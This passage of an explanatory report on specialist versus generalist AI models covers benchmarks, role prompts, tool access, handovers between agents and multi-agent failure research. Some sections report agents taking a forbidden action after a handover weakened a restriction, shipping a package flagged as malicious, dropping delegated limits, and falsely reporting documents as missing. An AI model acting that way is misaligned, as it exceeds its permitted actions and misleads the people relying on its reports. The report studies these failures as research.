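SkillWeave compares less favourably with larger generalists. The paper's abstract says that a 9-billion-parameter SkillWeave model surpasses a 32-billion-parameter one, but on agent tasks the paper's results place it only "within 5%" of that model, though it runs 4.2 times as fast. SkillWeave also beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at maths, by 62.5 to 54.4, but lost to it on both coding tests. Swappable modules look like a good way to get more from a fixed amount of memory, but a buyer who can afford the larger model may not need them.

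### Fields and narrow jobs

A model sold as a specialist may have no advantage in its own field. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base: Meta's general version, the cosmology assistant cosmosage, and the chemistry model Chem-R. The general version did at least as well as the specialists in every area of science, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry. Each specialist answered some questions that the general version missed, but these were spread about evenly across all the fields. If the extra training had produced real expertise, more of these questions should have come from the specialist's own field.

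A second comparison used OLMo 3, a general model from a different family, and gave similar results, even though the chemistry model, ChemDFM-R, had twice as many parameters.

These results are about particular published models. Meta had also trained its general version well beyond the shared base, so the experiment compares two kinds of further training. Cosmology is a small part of physics, so the physics questions are a slightly unfair test of cosmosage. None of the models could use tools. Still, the label "chemistry model" on a model's information page is evidently as weak a guide to ability as a skill listed on an agent card.

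Specialist training has been more clearly successful in medicine. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes versions of the general model Gemma 3 with further training on medical text and images. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams, the version with 27 billion parameters scored 87.7 per cent, compared with 74.9 for the plain Gemma 3 of the same size. With 4 billion parameters, the scores were 64.4 and 50.7. Medical training added 13 to 14 points at each size, but the plain 27-billion-parameter model scored 10.5 points higher than the medically trained 4-billion-parameter model.

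Specialisation can make up for a far greater difference in model size when the job is narrow. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters only to choose tools. Each test request needs several tools from a collection of 1,419, and the model succeeds only if it selects exactly the right set. The model first splits the request into substeps. A keyword search then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each substep, and the model picks one.

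Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, wrote worked examples for the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded plans and choices separately. A choice earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for a plan depends on what the search finds:

$$R = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of substeps, $m$ is the number whose search finds a needed tool not already matched to an earlier substep, $N$ is the number of tools needed, and $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th such tool in its search results. Suppose a request needs two tools and the plan has three substeps. One search puts the first tool at the top, another puts the second tool in second place, and the last finds nothing useful. Then $P$ is 2/3, $Q$ is 0.75, and the reward is about 0.71. Dropping the useless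 substep raises the reward to 0.86, so the model learns to write short plans, worded so that the search ranks the needed tools high.

After training, the largest of the three models chose exactly the right tools for 41.5 per cent of 2,124 test requests, and the smallest for 37.6 per cent. Maverick scored 30.6 per cent with the best of four prompting methods. The 8-billion-parameter model had already reached 36.2 per cent after the first stage of training, beating Maverick, which had written its training examples. This was possible because Maverick was given the correct answers when it planned the examples but not during the test.

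Part of the lead may come from familiarity with that key. The researchers used Maverick to help remove doubtful answers from it, then used the same filtered key for training and testing. A trained model could therefore learn the key's conventions, such as which of two near-identical tools it tends to list, while the prompted model was given only a few examples. Maverick is also well behind today's best general models, and a success rate of 41.5 per cent still means that most requests fail.

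Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, notes that the small models also worked on tool collections from other domains without more training, though their performance varied. They had specialised in splitting a request into parts and matching tool descriptions to them, a procedure that doesn't depend on one set of tools. A router that reads agent cards does nearly the same job. Moore also points out that the experiment measured only the choice of tools, not whether the tools then completed the task. The method assumes independent substeps with one tool each, so it would suit a travel booking better than the drug-company memo.

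Differences in the general models' earlier training probably explain much of the difference between these results. Developers train general models heavily on science questions, so a chemistry specialist has to improve on extensive earlier training. Developers are less likely to have trained general models to name an exact set of tools from a list of 1,419. A program can also check tool choices, which makes rewards easy to compute. For the memo, this suggests training a specialist to find change-of-ownership clauses, a narrow job with checkable answers, before trying to train one for licensing law as a whole.

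### Specialists as a stage in training a generalist

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained specialists separately and then combined them. This is an alternative both to mixed training, which did poorly in SkillWeave, and to keeping the specialists permanently separate. The team started with UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It had to learn five programs: a code editor (VS Code), an image editor (GIMP), a media player (VLC), and LibreOffice's slide and text editors (Impress and Writer).

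A model, rather than a person, proposed the training tasks for a program and made them harder as the agent improved. A judge model marked every action in the agent's attempts as useful or harmful. Reinforcement learning then encouraged actions like the useful ones and discouraged the harmful ones. The researchers ran three rounds of this process.

They built a generalist in two ways. They trained one agent on all five programs from the start. For the other, they trained five specialists, collected 3,500 successful attempts from them, and trained a fresh copy of UI-TARS to imitate those attempts. Training one model to imitate others is called distillation. They then gave the distilled agent a further round of reinforcement learning on all five programs. The table gives success rates in per cent.

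| | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS before training | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Generalist trained directly | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| Five separate specialists | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Generalist made from specialists | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

The directly trained generalist did worse than the specialists on four of the five programs, while the generalist made from the specialists beat them on all five. These differences are small, and there were only 23 VS Code tasks, so one extra success in a run raises that score by more than four points. But two older training methods that the researchers adapted for comparison also produced slightly better specialists than generalists, which makes the specialists' advantage over the directly trained generalist more credible.

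The final round of training seems to have been essential. The paper lists a general model trained only by imitation at 27.9 per cent. If this is the distilled agent before its last round, distillation alone lost more than four points compared with the specialists. Reinforcement learning on all five programs then added 6.6 points, so the winning generalist had training that no specialist received. Sun and colleagues stopped training the specialists after three rounds because the gains had levelled off, so more rounds would probably not have helped much. More practice on one program also could not have given a specialist the generalist's experience with the other four. Finding a menu or recovering from a wrong click is much the same in a text editor as in a slide editor.

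The order of training therefore matters as much as the choice between one model and five. An untrained agent that practises five programs at once rarely succeeds at any of them and gets conflicting signals. An agent that first imitates successful attempts in all five starts from a much better position.

This suggests that a specialist's lead is temporary in any field where the developer of a general model can train the next version on the specialist's successful solutions. The experiment was small, with a model far behind current ones and tasks that take a human expert fewer than 20 steps, so it can't show how often this happens at the leading laboratories. The lead should last longer where the work is confidential, because its owner may refuse to let anyone train on it.

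### Why an ideal generalist never loses

In theory, specialist models need not have any advantage. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves that an ideal generalist matches every specialist at the specialist's own task. The proof concerns which situations a model can tell apart. For example, one licence might survive a sale of the company while an otherwise identical licence ends. A model that treats the two as the same situation will sometimes predict the wrong text about them.

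Let $\Delta_t$ be the loss of accuracy in predicting the next token on task $t$ that comes from situations the model fails to tell apart. It is measured against the best prediction anyone could make who knew the true situation, so it can't be negative. If a generalist trains on an equal mixture of $T$ tasks, its loss on the mixture is the average

$$\Delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

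An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number is zero, so a generalist with no such loss on the mixture has none on any task, and no specialist can do better. The theorem also covers specialists outside their own field. A specialist in clinical trials may never have needed to distinguish the two licences. If it doesn't distinguish them, its loss on the licence check is above zero, and the ideal generalist beats it on any mixture of work that includes such licences.

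The theorem assumes that the generalist has already reached zero, which real models don't do, partly because their capacity is limited. Dalla Riva represents this limit as a penalty for each distinction a model keeps, and shows that the model keeps a distinction only if it improves predictions, on average, by more than the penalty. Suppose that distinguishing the two licences improves predictions by 0.05 in licence work and not at all elsewhere, and that the penalty is 0.02. A licence specialist keeps the distinction, but a generalist that divides its training equally among five kinds of work drops it, because the average gain is only 0.01. Dalla Riva acknowledges that real training has no such explicit penalty, but the example shows how a small generalist can lose details that matter in only one field.

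Limited data is another obstacle. Dalla Riva gives a number of training examples that is enough to guarantee, with high probability, that a model learns every distinction it needs:

$$n \ge \frac{2C^2}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2}\left(\log 2M + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

In this formula, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one token, $\gamma$ is the smallest loss that any missing distinction causes, $\varepsilon$ is the error left by imperfect training, $M$ is the number of ways to group the situations, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure. Twenty situations can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. For that many situations, with $C$ at 4.6, $\gamma$ at 0.01, no training error and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a bound of about 15 million examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound is very cautious. But it shows why rare distinctions need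 more examples. If a distinction matters in only one of five tasks, $\gamma$ for the mixture is at most a fifth of what it is for the specialist, and the bound grows at least 25-fold.

Even a model that can tell the two licences apart may fail to use the difference when it answers. Dalla Riva calls the resulting loss a decoding gap and leaves open how large it is in real models. Step-by-step reasoning can reduce the gap, and training on the exact form of the task presumably can too. Such training may partly explain the success of the small tool choosers from Zhou and colleagues, since a large general model can already split requests and match descriptions to some extent.

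The theorem also leaves out cost. It counts a generalist as equal to a specialist if their predictions match, even if the generalist has 50 times as many parameters, while a company that checks thousands of licences a day would choose the specialist. The proof covers only text prediction, and the accompanying experiments use tiny models that can be inspected completely. For large models, the theorem mainly identifies where a specialist's advantage could come from. The specialist may be cheaper, or it may have learned details that the generalist had no room for, saw too rarely, or can't yet use.

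### Changing only the instructions

A prompt can only draw on knowledge and skills the model already has, so there is less reason to expect much from one that only assigns a role.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave models from four families 2,410 factual questions, with 162 different roles in the system prompt, including relationships such as "mother" and professions such as "lawyer". Adding a role generally did not improve accuracy. Picking the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but their methods for predicting that role did no better than picking at random. Much of the apparent benefit is therefore likely to be luck, because with 162 attempts at a question, some will be right by chance.

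*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result when it tested six newer models on difficult graduate-level questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field did not reliably improve its answers, and telling it that it was a layperson or a small child often made them worse. Evidently, a prompt can more easily keep a model from using its knowledge than give it new knowledge.

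Instructions about how to do the work have much larger effects. Zhou and colleagues ran Maverick, with its weights unchanged, through four procedures for choosing tools. Browsing a catalogue by category gave a success rate of 8.6 per cent, and the procedure designed for the small trained models gave 10.1. Splitting the request and letting Maverick write and revise its own searches gave 28.4, and one continuous line of reasoning with up to six searches gave 30.6. The better procedures also allowed more searches, so extra computation may explain part of their advantage, but the threefold difference is still far larger than any in the tests of roles. Comparing a specialist with a badly prompted generalist can therefore be very misleading. If the researchers had tried Maverick only with the procedure designed for the small models, the small model would have appeared to be four times as good.

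*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that combines roles with a procedure. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs, and one checks the panel's work. The panel starts with a short summary of a difficult published case. To learn more, it has to ask questions or order tests, which have prices.

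Using OpenAI's o3, the panel diagnosed about 80 per cent of cases correctly and spent roughly $2,400 per case on tests. Working alone, o3 diagnosed almost 79 per cent correctly and spent about $7,850. The panel therefore cut testing costs by about 70 per cent but barely improved accuracy. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain in accuracy across the models tested was about 11 percentage points. Running several panels and combining their conclusions raised accuracy with o3 to 85.5 per cent, but the extra runs could explain that improvement even if the roles contributed nothing.

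The savings are impressive, but they may not require five doctor roles. One role exists to question expensive tests, and a developer could put the same instruction in a single prompt, along with the checklist and the search for contrary evidence. A clean test would compare the panel with one agent that has all of these instructions and the same number of model calls. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases, and physicians with reference materials on 36 per cent. That comparison is strong evidence about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the system's success comes from the panel.

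### Changing the tools and access

A tool can supply what neither training nor a prompt has given a model. In the experiment on choosing tools, for example, the small models trained with a keyword search, which Zhou and colleagues later replaced with a search model trained on the tool descriptions. According to Moore, this improved the results without any change to the small models. The search model is a very limited specialist that only ranks descriptions and leaves every decision to the language model.

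OpenAI used the same arrangement for a much harder task, designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). Specialised biology models have usually done this work. Here, the general-purpose GPT-6.2 worked out the designs by reasoning and writing code, and specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed signs of binding across five targets. OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11%, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

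A router choosing one model for this whole task would have given something up whether it picked the general model or a biology model. Keeping the general model in charge and letting it call the others avoids that choice. The 11 per cent figure is for the combined system, so finding out how much each part contributed would require running GPT-6.2 alone and the specialised models alone on the same targets.

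The biology models in this arrangement have specialised weights, but GPT-6.2 became better equipped for protein design simply by having access to them. Any other general model could have the same access. An advantage that comes from tools therefore disappears once the generalist gets them too. This also limits what a buyer can learn from the science comparison by Marjanović and colleagues. They switched tools off for every model to keep the comparison fair, and they note that tools help with many of the questions they used. The experiment can't show whether a general model with a chemistry database would widen its lead over Chem-R, or whether Chem-R would make better use of the database.

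Access to information differs from access to tools in that the information's owner may refuse to share it. The drug company might not let the buyer's agents read its licences before a deal, but might run a legal agent on its own servers that answers questions about them. No improvement in general models would remove that agent's advantage. However, the buyer would be relying on an agent that the seller controls, so it would have good reason to ask for the clause that supports each answer.

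## Handing work over, joining the results and checking them

A clause number helps the buyer check a legal answer only if the agent that uses the answer receives the number with it. The memo's plan includes several such handovers, and information can be lost at each one. At the end, someone has to join the parts and check that they fit together.

### From the trial data to the price

Suppose the trial reader reaches the following result (all figures are invented). The drug has a 60 per cent chance of approval if the regulator accepts tumour shrinkage as proof that it works, and 30 per cent if the regulator insists on proof of longer survival. The regulator is equally likely to do either, so the overall chance is 45 per cent. The drug worked only in patients with a certain mutation, who make up 40 per cent of the patients in the sales forecast. The company also has to run one more trial, which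 will cost 50 million euros.

The agent that codes the valuation receives this summary: "60 per cent chance of approval, one more trial needed, cost 50 million." It knows from the forecast that sales to all patients would be worth $1,000 million today, and that other costs come to $100 million. It calculates the highest sensible price, in millions of dollars, as

$$0.60 \times 1000 - 100 - 50 = 450$$

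With the full result, and a euro worth $1.10, the price would be

$$0.45 \times 0.40 \times 1000 - 100 - 55 = 25$$

The summary dropped an assumption about the patients, a caveat about approval and the currency. Restoring the assumption lowers the price from $450 million to $90 million. Also restoring the caveat lowers it to $30 million, and restoring the currency lowers it by only another $5 million.

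Both agents did their own part correctly. The tests in the plan don't catch the error, because a second reader can recompute the trial result, the price falls when approval becomes less likely, and the 60 per cent in the memo matches a figure in the trial report. The plan also sends the trial reading directly to the agent writing the recommendation. That agent could notice the mutation, but only if it receives the report and not the same summary.

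### What summaries leave out

Summaries preserve facts much better than the conditions attached to them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise office conversations for another agent. The conversations contained both facts the next agent needed, such as times and decisions, and remarks that qualified or restricted information, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". When summaries were limited to 25 words, none of the three main models dropped a needed fact entirely, but 25 to 39 per cent of the remarks disappeared. Most remarks survived when the limit was looser.

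The wording of a remark also mattered. GPT-5-mini revealed private information in 35 of 48 outputs when the information came with the advice "use discretion", and in 2 of 48 when it came with a direct instruction not to disclose it. The trial reader should therefore tell the coder to use 45 per cent, since a note that approval "may depend on the regulator" is easy to ignore.

A handover can also weaken a restriction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handovers that turn an order to stop into a caveat, or a named duty into an optional check. In one condition with 120 runs, the restriction lost its force in 34.2 per cent of runs, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 30.8 per cent.

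A summary cannot contain what its writer hasn't yet worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated this problem from careless writing by building 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and a model that is given them nearly always does well. In the basic experiment, eight agents took turns playing one attempt each, with each agent receiving a 300-character note from the previous one and writing a new note for the next.

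All six models learned less this way than when one agent played all eight attempts and kept its history. The chain lost 19 to 48 per cent of what a model gained from experience. After eight attempts, it had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four, or after fewer than four for two of the models. Liu then varied what the agents could see. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, out of 5, on the ten games where its chain lost most.

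| What the next player received | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | The full record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own history (one player throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played throughout, so changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once lowered the score by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8 points, 70 per cent of the total loss. An observation that seems unimportant after one attempt may explain the game after three attempts, but by then the notes no longer contain it.

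Asking the writer to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open didn't help. The score was 1.57, slightly lower than with the ordinary note. A longer note did help, and the chain scored 3.83 with a note of 1,500 characters.

These games are artificial, and the table covers only the worst ten. Over all 56 games, the same model's loss was 0.64 points out of 5. Still, the practical advice takes little effort to follow. If the trial reader's result passes through an orchestrator to the coder and then to the memo writer, each summary should come from the trial report, not from the previous summary. The same applies to a single agent that summarises its own history when its context fills up, so a generalist also suffers handover loss on a long enough task.

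### Summaries, structured outputs, files and transcripts

An agent can hand over a free-text summary, a structured output with fixed fields, a file in shared storage, or the full transcript of its work.

| Format | Preserves | Tends to lose | Cost to the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Main facts and conclusions | Caveats, units, assumptions | Very low |
| Structured output | Everything that has a field | Anything without a field | Low, once somebody has designed the fields |
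| Shared file | The source, with its tables and page numbers | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Only the pages it opens |
| Full transcript | The whole course of the work | Little, but important points are hard to find | High, and it recurs at every step |

If the trial reader's transcript is 60,000 tokens long and the coder rereads it at each of 20 steps, the coder processes 1.2 million additional tokens. A 500-token summary would add 10,000. A transcript also includes abandoned ideas and outdated figures, and competing material like this causes most of the harm in a crowded context.

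A model may also continue another model's transcript badly. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) covers software repairs that one Claude model began and another finished. Telling the second model that a different one had done the earlier work improved results modestly and raised the cost slightly, but didn't recover everything lost in the handoff. Liu's new agents didn't have this problem when given a full record, perhaps because each took over from an agent running the same model and saw only that agent's actions, not its reasoning.

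For the trial result, a structured output might look like this:

```
chance of approval:  0.45
depends on:          0.60 if shrinkage is enough, 0.30 if not
patients:            mutation carriers, 40% of the forecast
further trial:       50 million EUR
source:              trial report, pages 41 to 58
```

A missing unit or condition is much easier to spot in a record with fixed fields than in a paragraph. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which compares ways for one coding agent to take over from another, describes similar records, with fields for what changed, what evidence the first agent saw, what remains uncertain, what needs checking and what the next agent may have to undo. Free-text notes were competitive in several conditions, so fixed fields aren't always worth the effort. They were most useful after a test had failed, because the code alone doesn't show what the previous agent tried.

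Fields help only if they are filled in correctly. Wang and colleagues labelled each fact with a list of who was allowed to see it. With correct labels, GPT-5-mini leaked nothing in 48 attempts. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong it leaked twice, and with the permissions reversed it leaked 44 times. The correct labels came from the researchers' answer key, and an agent that has to fill in the fields itself would make some of these errors.

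A short structured output with a link to the source file is probably best for most parts of the memo. The coder can work from five lines and open the trial report if a figure looks odd. But a link doesn't help an agent that isn't allowed to open the file, as with the seller's confidential licences. A full transcript could expose more of those licences than the seller agreed to.

### How handover loss raises the bar for routing

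The break-even calculation for routers assumed perfect handovers. Let $h$ be the probability that a handover preserves what matters, and suppose that the part fails whenever it doesn't. Routing then breaks even when

$$h\,[\,w + q(s-w)\,] = g \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = \frac{g/h - w}{s-w}$$

where $g$, $s$ and $w$ are again the success rates of the generalist, the right specialist and a wrong one, and $q$ is the router's accuracy. With $g$ at 0.80, $s$ at 0.90, $w$ at 0.50 and $h$ at 0.95, the break-even accuracy rises from 0.75 to about 0.86.

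Most subtasks involve two handovers, because the specialist receives a brief and returns a result. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what matters, $h$ is about 0.90, and the router has to be right 97 per cent of the time to match the generalist. If $h$ falls below $g/s$, which is 0.89 here, even a perfect router does worse than the generalist.

It is pessimistic to assume that every damaged handover ruins the specialist's part of the task. If the specialist still succeeds half the time after a damaged handover, the break-even accuracy with a single handover that is 95 per cent reliable is 0.79. Losing the patient group would make the price wrong, but losing the currency would hardly matter, so an orchestrator should take most care over the few items that could reverse the recommendation.

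### Joining the parts

The simplest way to join results is concatenation, which puts them one after another and leaves any contradictions for the board to find. In synthesis, an agent reads all the results and writes one account. Voting gives several agents the same question and uses the most common answer. A final check compares the finished product with a set of requirements and can follow any of these methods.

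Of these, only synthesis can resolve incompatible assumptions. Suppose the trial reader expects approval in 2031, the legal agent finds that the main patent expires in 2035, and the sales forecast assumes ten years without competition. Each result may be sound by itself, but the approval and patent dates leave only four years of protected sales. Averaging four and ten would give seven years, which none of the results supports. A synthesising agent can notice the conflict if all three results include their dates.

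When the results conflict, the synthesiser has to know where each figure came from. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because a successor often gets two partial accounts, the system's records and the previous worker's report. A model given both accounts and asked for a summary may still write one that departs from them. For the patent, the synthesiser should keep both dates with their sources and send the sales forecast back for correction.

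Voting suits questions that several agents can answer independently. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, voting adds nothing. Copies of one model often behave alike. In an early version of a game-building experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the shared code the same name. Voting also can't combine the trial reading with the licence check, because they answer different questions.

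Discussion before a vote can lead to a worse decision when the decisive facts are divided among the agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So if only the legal agent knows that the university can end the licence, a vote is a poor way to decide whether to buy the company.

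*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three related failures in teams that estimated probabilities, with a case of each. In one case, criticism from peers made a minority abandon its view. In another, seeking consensus pulled the estimate towards the midpoint. In the third, a pipeline gave a confident answer because no later stage checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

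### Who checks what

Agents rarely check each other's facts unless they are made to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had private information and worked for different people or organisations. Checks happened only when the system enforced them. The agents sometimes reran a calculation, but the researchers found no case in which one went back to a source to test another's factual claim, though their partly automated tagging could have missed some.

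Agents in the runs also failed to join their work correctly. Lead agents submitted their work before the others had replied, and reported documents as "not provided" when another agent in the directory had them. Agents dropped or changed limits, such as a maximum price, when they delegated tasks. In one software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

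A program can perform some checks without a language model. *Maat* (2026) applies fixed rules at each handover, for example that all required fields are present and that names and other entities stay consistent across handovers. Such rules would catch a missing currency in the trial result but not a correctly formatted but wrong chance of approval, so a second agent should trace the few most important figures back to their sources.

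### A taxonomy of team failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known catalogue of these problems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 execution traces, which are complete logs of a team's work, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Expert annotators read about 150 traces, described what went wrong, and refined the failure categories until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full collection. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups, and the percentages below are shares of all recorded failures.

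| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task (11.8), losing the conversation history (2.8), disobeying the assigned role (1.5) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent's input (1.9), withholding information (0.85) |
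| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

Only three of these modes clearly require a team: disobeying a role, ignoring another agent and withholding information. Together they make up about 4 per cent of the failures. A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. The taxonomy therefore describes how teams fail, but the failure percentages don't measure how much harm comes from using a team.

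The small share for withheld information doesn't prove that handovers are safe either. A log shows the summary the coder received, but an annotator would have to know the trial report to see that the summary left out the mutation. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), failed team runs often finish without any error signal, and language models used as judges can attribute the same failure to different causes. *Maat* points out that the shares also depend on the revision of the taxonomy.

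The original traces came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same 14 modes to 310 runs with newer models. In each run, a single agent investigated faults in computer systems, which confirms that most of the modes aren't specific to teams. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 failure modes, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

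Incorrect checking was the best predictor of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which gives figures for the same three models, it occurred in 66 per cent of Gemini's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones. The gaps between failed and successful runs for the other two models were 40 and 44 percentage points. Repeating steps, the most common failure in the original data, appeared in more than 90 per cent of Kimi K2's successful runs. A frequent "failure" like this may do little damage, because looking at the same measurement twice is often sensible in fault-finding.

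Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring an agent to produce evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it declares success. They also report that, in earlier work, manual fixes such as better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6 per cent, while structural changes, such as adding a summarising agent or firm rules for stopping, improved it by up to 53 per cent. These are the best results from different experiments, so they don't show that structural changes always help more.

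### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can miss errors even when one of its agents could find them all, if each agent thinks finding them is another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided a program into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The researchers compared each team with a single agent that wrote the whole program.

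In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27 of them. That brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so no program can meet both goals. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the most popular were mostly misinformation. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

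| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A single agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave, and a model with a small gap on one task may have a large one on another. In ten further tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. On these tasks, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, Opus 4.7 had one in some cases, and the other models had smaller gaps.

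These gaps measure a choice between two goals rather than ability. A team that misses more sepsis cases also spends less, so calling the team worse assumes that the single agent struck the right balance. With Mythos Preview, though, the original team's choice was extreme. It can't have caught more than about 16 per cent of cases on average, because the most successful change to the team raised that share by 84 percentage points.

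The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who could also handle it. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents did. The next table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The middle column gives the share of the sepsis gain that these three steps statistically account for.

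| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | Share explained | News gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. In the sepsis task, this restored the testing and fixing that the ordinary team had neglected. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work. It barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module. Combining the two measures was the most reliable approach, probably because they worked in different ways.

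A group chat gave the agents a place to raise problems but made nobody responsible for solving them. It improved Mythos Preview's result on the sepsis task by 54 points but did not help Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Mutual review was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and so was telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. Agents can also lack the authority to act on a problem they find. The security agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' release warned of the danger, but its warning went unheeded and it had no power to stop the release.

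The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap between team and single agent, a share that was not statistically significant. A safety lead without the document also made almost no difference on that task. Even on the sepsis task, the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the percentages in the middle column don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The study also tested only Anthropic models.

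The closest equivalent for the memo is to make one agent responsible for the final price, give it the trial report and the licences, and let it correct the valuation program. It should run the program on the real figures and check whether the forecast covers the same patients as the trial. The manager's document would list the assumptions that all parts must share, such as the currency, the approval date and the patient group. This extends the findings to accuracy, which the experiments didn't measure directly, but the lost mutation is the sort of problem that can be missed when neither of two assignments covers it.

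### Shared work and newer models

Anthropic's game-building experiment, published in August 2026, shows how quickly coordination can change from one model generation to the next. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code.

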